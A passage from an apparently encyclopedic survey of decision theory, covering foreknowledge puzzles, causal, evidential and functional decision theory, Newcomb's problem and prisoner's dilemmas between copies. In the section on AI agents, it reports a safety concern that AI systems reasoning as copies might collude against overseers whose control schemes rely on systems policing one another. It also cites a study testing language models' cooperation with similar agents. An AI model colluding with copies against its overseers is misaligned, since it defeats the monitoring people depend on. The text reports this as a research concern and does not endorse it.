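The same pattern appears in real statistics. Among babies with low birth weight, those whose mothers smoke are less likely to die than those whose mothers do not, because the other causes of low birth weight are more dangerous. Stern imagines an oracle telling a woman early in pregnancy that her baby will have low birth weight. Under Hitchcock's rule, this correlation would be a reason for her to start smoking.

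Stern's repair is to treat the foreseen fact as if an intervention had brought it about too. If F is the foreknowledge and E is the agent's ordinary evidence, the rule becomes:

S(a) = sum over worlds w of P_do(A=a, F)(w | E) × D(w)

The agent now supposes that something unrelated to her kick or the burglar brings the door down. The chance of a burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whether she kicks or not, so kicking would only hurt her foot. In the simple lungs case, she should still smoke.

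This way of updating is sometimes accurate. Suppose a scan shows that an agent's lungs are already black, but the published causal model she is using has a variable for their condition only after she decides whether to smoke. She knows that black lungs stay black, so she has to set that later variable to "black". Her present choice did not blacken her lungs, so she is right to treat their condition as fixed from outside.

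In the oracle cases, though, the repair conflicts with ordinary Bayesian updating, in which an agent conditions on exactly what she has learned. The agent with the crystal ball has learned that her door will fall, but not that it will fall for reasons unrelated to her kick or the burglar. Stern agrees that it would be a mistake for her to believe this. He suggests that she should set aside the other possibilities while she deliberates, because a choice is genuine only if she treats it as independent of everything she has evidence about. He takes this idea partly from Frank Ramsey, who held that our present choices are, for us, irrelevant to any past event, and extends it to parts of the future that the agent already knows. He also admits that the conflict may be the start of a new argument against causal decision theory.

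The repair is also incomplete. In Egan's library case, the agent learns only that not every book survived, but an intervention would have to settle whether one book survived or none did. Stern suggests a weaker manipulation that rules out the outcome in which every book survived and leaves the other two open. But more than one manipulation would do this, and they can give different probabilities.

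Stern mentions in a note that his rule may also give counterintuitive advice by breaking the link between a foreseen fact and its other causes. The fallen door shows how serious this could be. Suppose the agent has a third option, paying $100 to store her valuables elsewhere. If she treats the fallen door as the result of an intervention, she puts the chance of a burglary at 1 in 1,000 and expects to lose only $10 by leaving them at home, so storage is not worth the money. But if she does not kick the door down, only the burglar can, so the rule stops her from paying for good news by making her ignore evidence of a burglary.

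### Paying for good news

Gallow rejects both interventionist rules and defends the orthodox order. In his main case against Hitchcock, Santa has left one gift for you and one for your sister. One contains this year's hottest toy and the other a lump of coal, and you think each gift is equally likely to contain the toy. You have a sticker to put on one of the gifts, but it doesn't affect who opens which gift. The oracle says that the gift you put the sticker on will contain the toy.

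Under Hitchcock's rule, you first suppose that you put the sticker on a particular gift, and then condition on the oracle's news. You are then certain to get the toy if you put the sticker on your own gift and the coal if you put it on your sister's, so the rule requires you to put it on your own. In the orthodox order, you condition on the news first, which leaves you with a 50% chance of having the toy. Moving the sticker would change nothing, so it doesn't matter where you put it.

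Gallow objects to Hitchcock's answer by supposing that your sister has the sticker. She values the toy at $100, and it will cost her $90 to put the sticker on her own gift. Under Hitchcock's rule she should pay, since she would expect to come out $10 ahead. But if you could see inside the gifts, you would know, whatever you saw, that she was about to spend $90 on something that has no effect on what she gets. Lewis accused evidential decision theorists of "managing the news" in this way, and Gallow concludes that Hitchcock has sided with them.

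Someone who thinks the agent should kick down her door probably won't mind this result. But it is a problem for Meek and Glymour's claim that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree only about whether a choice is an intervention. Both can agree that placing the sticker is an intervention, but an evidentialist will still want it on her own gift, while an orthodox causalist won't care where it goes.

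### "It will happen" and "it will happen whatever I do"

Gallow also disagrees with Stern about the blackened lungs. Stern defends smoking by saying that "you already know that your lungs will blacken no matter what you do". Gallow replies that the oracle said only that they *will* blacken. He also assumes that hardly anything except smoking blackens lungs. On that assumption, if a friend hears the prophecy, smokes and dies of lung cancer, her choice killed her, and she would have lived had she abstained. If she instead finds herself abstaining, she should start to doubt the prophecy.

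An interventionist can answer part of this objection by conditioning on the oracle's prediction that the agent's lungs will blacken, rather than on the blackening itself. Suppose that lungs blacken in 90% of smokers and 0.1% of nonsmokers, and that the oracle is right 99% of the time for both groups. Given the prediction, her lungs are about 99.9% likely to blacken if she intervenes to smoke, but only about 9% likely if she intervenes to abstain, because the oracle is more likely to be wrong than a nonsmoker's lungs are to blacken. Hitchcock's rule then gives her a strong reason to abstain. But if the oracle is wrong only once in a million times, the probability is above 99.8% even if she abstains, so Gallow's objection still applies.

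Gallow has a simpler case against Stern's rule. An agent can take either $1 or $100, and the oracle tells her that in ten minutes she will be $100 richer. Stern's rule holds the $100 gain fixed whatever she does, so it allows her to take the $1. If the oracle is infallible, Hitchcock's rule leaves the value of taking the $1 undefined, because after that intervention the agent would be conditioning on something impossible.

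The orthodox order has a cost of its own, which Gallow illustrates with a pauper who must go into battle tomorrow. The pauper's chance of surviving is 90% with armor and 10% without, but armor would cost his life savings. The oracle tells him that he will survive. Under Hitchcock's rule he should save his money, since he will survive either way. Gallow values survival at 10 and keeping the savings at 1, and lets c be the pauper's credence that he will buy the armor. The orthodox values are then:

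Buy: 9 + c

Don't buy: 11 − 9c

So the pauper should buy the armor if he is more than 20% confident that he will buy it, and keep his money if he is less confident. Gallow explains that if the pauper does buy the armor, it probably saves his life, and if he doesn't, he turns out not to need it. Gallow still thinks it is a defect in CDT that its advice depends on what the agent expects to do, but he points out that this also happens without foreknowledge. In a well-known case, Death waits in whichever of two cities he has predicted you will visit. The more confident you are that you will go to one, the more reason CDT gives you to go to the other.

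Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, think that cases like these cannot settle which decision theory is correct. They hold that foreknowledge can make a causalist's choice look absurd without making it irrational. This reply defends orthodox CDT against Egan and Price, but evidentialists and people who pay $90 to move a sticker can use it too.

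## What should count as the intervention when a predictor can read or copy the agent's reasoning?

Hitchcock and Stern disagree about how an agent should use foreknowledge, but both have her intervene on her physical act. Researchers in agent foundations, who study how an artificial agent would ideally reason, doubt that the act is the right thing to intervene on. An artificial agent's act is the output of a program, and people or other programs may be able to inspect that program, simulate it or run a second copy.

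MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that humans rarely meet exact copies of themselves, whereas anyone who has an AI system's source code or model weights can duplicate it. They add that the question matters for safety because some proposals for controlling AI rely on several systems policing one another, and systems that reason as copies might collude against their overseers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tests whether language models cooperate more when they learn how similar the other agent is to them. One of its measures of similarity is how often two models give the same answers to decision-theory questions, such as whether exact copies should cooperate.

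### A prisoner's dilemma between copies

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, describe a prisoner's dilemma between two identical deterministic agents. Each knows that the other is identical, and they choose without communicating. The agent's payoffs are:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Neither act causes the other, so intervening on the agent's act leaves the copy's act alone. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, the expected payoffs are:

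Cooperate: 2p

Defect: 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1

CDT therefore recommends defecting, whatever p is. The copy reasons the same way, so each gets 1 when both could have had 2. Soares and Fallenstein object that this calculation gives weight to impossible outcomes, in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Cutting the act off from its causes leaves out the fact that the same program, given the same input, produces the same output.

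Many causal decision theorists accept that the agent should defect even against a perfect copy. Soares and Fallenstein agree that a programmer who can alter one of the agents after the copying should make it defect, because the change doesn't affect the other agent. But an agent who is still deliberating is in a different position, because the copy's program will reach the same conclusion as hers.

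The copies don't have to be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability q, the expected payoff is 2q conditional on cooperating and q + 3(1 − q), or 3 − 2q, conditional on defecting. Cooperating has the higher conditional payoff whenever q is above 75%. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI system in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who can predict its choice with 90% accuracy. The conditional payoffs are then 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting.

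CDT's advice also changes with time. Before the copying, an agent who follows CDT would rewrite herself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and she would get 2 instead of 1. Just after the copying, she would turn down the same opportunity, even though her preferences are the same.

### Intervening on the decision procedure

Adding the shared source code to the graph as a common cause does not help, because an intervention on the act cuts the arrow from the code, just as it cuts the arrow from the disposition in Newcomb's problem. In another case, no ordinary common cause explains the correlation. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, imagines that Mayan engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never had contact, each build a calculator and multiply 758,439 by 990,452. You know that both machines work, but you don't know the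 product. If you learn that the third digit on the Chinese machine is odd, you should be sure that the third digit on the Mayan machine is odd too. But you already know the physical state of both machines, so the causal Markov condition would make their outputs independent in an ordinary causal graph.

Altair is explaining timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT. The theory adds a "logical node" for the product itself, with arrows into both outputs. The agent's decision procedure is also a computation, so it gets a node too, with arrows into every act and prediction that depends on the procedure's output.

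Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that you should choose as if fixing the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares define it by changing the formula for CDT:

CDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

FDT(P, G, x) = the act a that maximizes E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

Here P is the agent's probabilities, G is her graph, x is what she has observed (Obs), and E(V) is the expected payoff. Inside the do-operator, FDT(P, G, x) is a variable in the graph that represents the procedure's output on those inputs.

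In Newcomb's problem, this variable has arrows into both the act and the prediction. Setting it to "one box" makes the opaque box 99% likely to be full, and setting it to "two boxes" makes the box 99% likely to be empty. FDT therefore gives the same totals as EDT and recommends one box. Hitchcock's metatheory already lets us ask what the agent would get by intervening on her disposition before the prediction. Under FDT, a rational agent should ask a similar question when she chooses, but the intervention is on a mathematical fact about a procedure instead of on her disposition.

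In the smoking case, FDT recommends smoking, as CDT does. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the gene works by making people like smoking, and that the agent can't tell whether she has it. People with the gene therefore run the decision procedure on different preferences from people without it. The agent intervenes on what the procedure outputs for someone who likes smoking. This doesn't change who has the gene or who gets cancer. If p is the probability that she has the gene, smoking is better by p × $1,000.

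Yudkowsky and Soares nonetheless call the smoking problem "badly confused". If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the gene. They prefer a case called XOR blackmail. An agent has heard a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether this is true and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of these is true:

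- There are no termites, and she will pay.
- There are termites, and she will not pay.

Once she has the letter, paying is proof that her house is fine, so EDT recommends paying. The tickle defense doesn't help, because she would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. Under FDT she should refuse, because the output of her procedure affects only whether she gets the letter, not whether she has termites. CDT also recommends refusing.

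FDT can also disagree with both EDT and CDT. Suppose the boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the predictor puts $1 million in the second box only after predicting that the agent would take just that box if she saw it full. The agent sees the million. EDT and CDT condition on what she sees, so both recommend taking the extra $1,000. Hitchcock's rule gives the same recommendation because it also conditions on her evidence, though only after the intervention. Under FDT, what she sees determines only *which* variable she intervenes on, here her procedure's output on seeing a full box. If that output were "two boxes", the second box would probably have been empty, so FDT recommends leaving the $1,000.

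### One graph for all three theories

MacDermott and colleagues compare the theories by adding a variable for the agent's decision rule, which specifies what she will do given each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem the rule influences both the act and the prediction, so it replaces the disposition. The theories then evaluate these quantities:

EDT: E(V | Act = a, Obs = x)

CDT: E(V | do(Act = a), Obs = x)

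FDT: E(V | do(Rule = r))

The prisoner's dilemma between copies shows that "do(Rule = r)" is ambiguous. Suppose a computer compiles both agents' rules from the same source code. An intervention could change the physical result of compiling one agent's code, leaving the copy unchanged, or it could change how that code compiles everywhere, including in the copy. MacDermott and colleagues call the graph for the first intervention causal and the graph for the second "logical-causal". FDT uses the second. MacDermott and colleagues also consider an "updateless" version of CDT, which intervenes on the rule in an ordinary causal graph and does not condition on what the agent has observed.

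| | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Copies' dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Updateless CDT | One box | One box | Defect |
| FDT | One box | One box | Cooperate |

An agent can take one box in Newcomb's problem without any unusual kind of causation if she intervenes on her rule instead of her act. She needs logical causation only when cooperating with a copy.

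Nobody knows how to learn about the logical causation that FDT relies on. In principle, researchers can estimate the probabilities that CDT needs by running a randomized trial, in which they assign acts to similar agents in a way no predictor could foresee. But no known experiment can show what would happen if a procedure gave a different output. MacDermott and colleagues call this FDT's "epistemic problem" and suggest that *conditioning* on the rule is probably an adequate substitute for FDT.

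Neither they nor Yudkowsky and Soares cite Hitchcock. Both papers take the do-operator from Pearl, so their connection to Hitchcock is a shared formalism.

### Supposing that a procedure has a different output

A deterministic procedure has only one possible output for a given input, just as 6,288 + 1,048 has only one possible sum. An agent using FDT must therefore suppose something mathematically false when she evaluates an act she won't choose. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that FDT's main drawback is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

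Schwarz raises this objection in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT recommends one box, then supposing that it recommends two implies both that the opaque box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

Soares and Fallenstein ran into the same difficulty. They describe an algorithm for updateless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, that searches for proofs of statements such as "if the program outputs this, the payoff is that", starting with the highest payoff. Searching for proofs removes the need to draw a graph or find the copies. But suppose a program always outputs "low" in a game that pays 3 for "high", 2 for "medium" and 1 for "low". Since the program provably never outputs "medium", the algorithm can trivially prove that if the program outputs "medium", the payoff is 3. It may then pick "medium" as the program's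 best option. This doesn't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself, but it shows that logical implication is not, in general, a guide to what would happen.

Schwarz also asks how much else would change if FDT gave a different answer. In his example, a man deciding whether to have children knows having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he values existing even if he is miserable. FDT therefore recommends having children, and its followers have much worse lives in this case than followers of CDT.

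Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is "technical rather than philosophical". Mathematicians reason sensibly about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false, even though it may be impossible for the conjecture to be false. The comparison is only partly helpful, because mathematicians don't yet know whether the conjecture is true, while an agent who has worked out what FDT recommends would be supposing something she knows to be false.

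They also argue that CDT is no better off. A deterministic agent can take only one act, so a causal decision theorist who evaluates another act is also imagining something that can't happen. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* answers that CDT holds fixed only which things depend causally on the act, not the initial conditions, so a causal decision theorist never has to imagine an agent who does one thing when the initial conditions determine that she does another. This seems right, because a different act in a deterministic world would require a different past or a different law of nature, and neither is a contradiction.

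Schwarz asks why FDT needs an impossible supposition. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes one box, which might have been true or false. William MacAskill observes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that many people in the online rationalist community take FDT very seriously, while academic decision theorists do not.

### Simulation, self-knowledge and education

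In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) argues that CDT can recommend one box without changing what counts as the intervention. He thinks a predictor could be almost perfect only by simulating the agent's thoughts. If the simulation is conscious, the agent can't tell whether she is the real person or the simulation, and if she is the simulation, her choice *causes* the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. If she thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and cares how much money the real person gets, one-boxing has a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000,000, and two-boxing a 50% chance of causing a gain of $1,000.

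Neal still recommends taking both boxes when the predictor relies on ordinary statistical patterns, and he still recommends defecting in the prisoner's dilemma. His argument gives copies no reason to cooperate, because whichever copy the agent is, her act does not affect the other's.

In *Mixed-Strategy Ratifiability Implies CDT=EDT*, agent-foundations researcher Abram Demski points out that CDT and EDT can differ only if the act is evidence about causes the agent hasn't observed. Suppose the agent chooses by setting a probability for each act, knows these probabilities, and sets none of them to zero, and that nothing else influences what she does. She then learns nothing new about the causes of her act from the act itself, so cutting it off from them makes no difference. In this case, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting against a copy.

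This is a version of the tickle defense, and it may apply to a program that can read its own source code. FDT still recommends one-boxing to such an agent, because it has her suppose that the procedure she knows gives a different output. Demski later became less optimistic about the general approach, because his framework can't represent XOR blackmail, where there seems to be a sense in which paying doesn't affect the termites.

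Sjölander avoids impossible suppositions by intervening on which decision theory people follow, as a government might through education. He cites Hitchcock among those who brought causal diagrams into decision theory, but objects that Hitchcock does not distinguish an agent's subjective probabilities from objective ones. Sjölander's model has separate variables for the agent's beliefs and her decision theory, and he compares the decision-theory variable to MacDermott and colleagues' decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, an arrow runs from that variable to the prediction, because the predictor may be able to detect signs of how the agent thinks.

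He then asks which theory would earn people the most if a policy-maker imposed it on everyone. Let x be the small prize and z the large one, and let Δ be how much more likely the predictor is to expect two-boxing if everyone follows CDT than if everyone follows EDT. Sjölander assumes that the agents' relevant beliefs are accurate, and that the predictor is good enough for followers of EDT to take one box. Then:

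Average payoff under CDT − average payoff under EDT = x − zΔ

CDT does better only if Δ is less than x/z, which is 0.001 with the usual prizes. If imposing CDT makes the predictor one percentage point more likely to expect two-boxing, people gain $1,000 from the transparent box but lose $10,000 on average from the opaque one. If the predictor uses only traits that a change of theory wouldn't affect, such as age and sex, Δ is zero and CDT is better by $1,000. Sjölander also assumes that theories recommending the same act lead to the same predictions, in which case FDT would do exactly as well as EDT.

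A causal decision theorist can accept all of this. CDT itself recommends teaching people to take one box if the lessons come early enough to influence the prediction. Sjölander's result concerns which theory to teach, and a causal decision theorist will still say that a student facing the boxes should take both.
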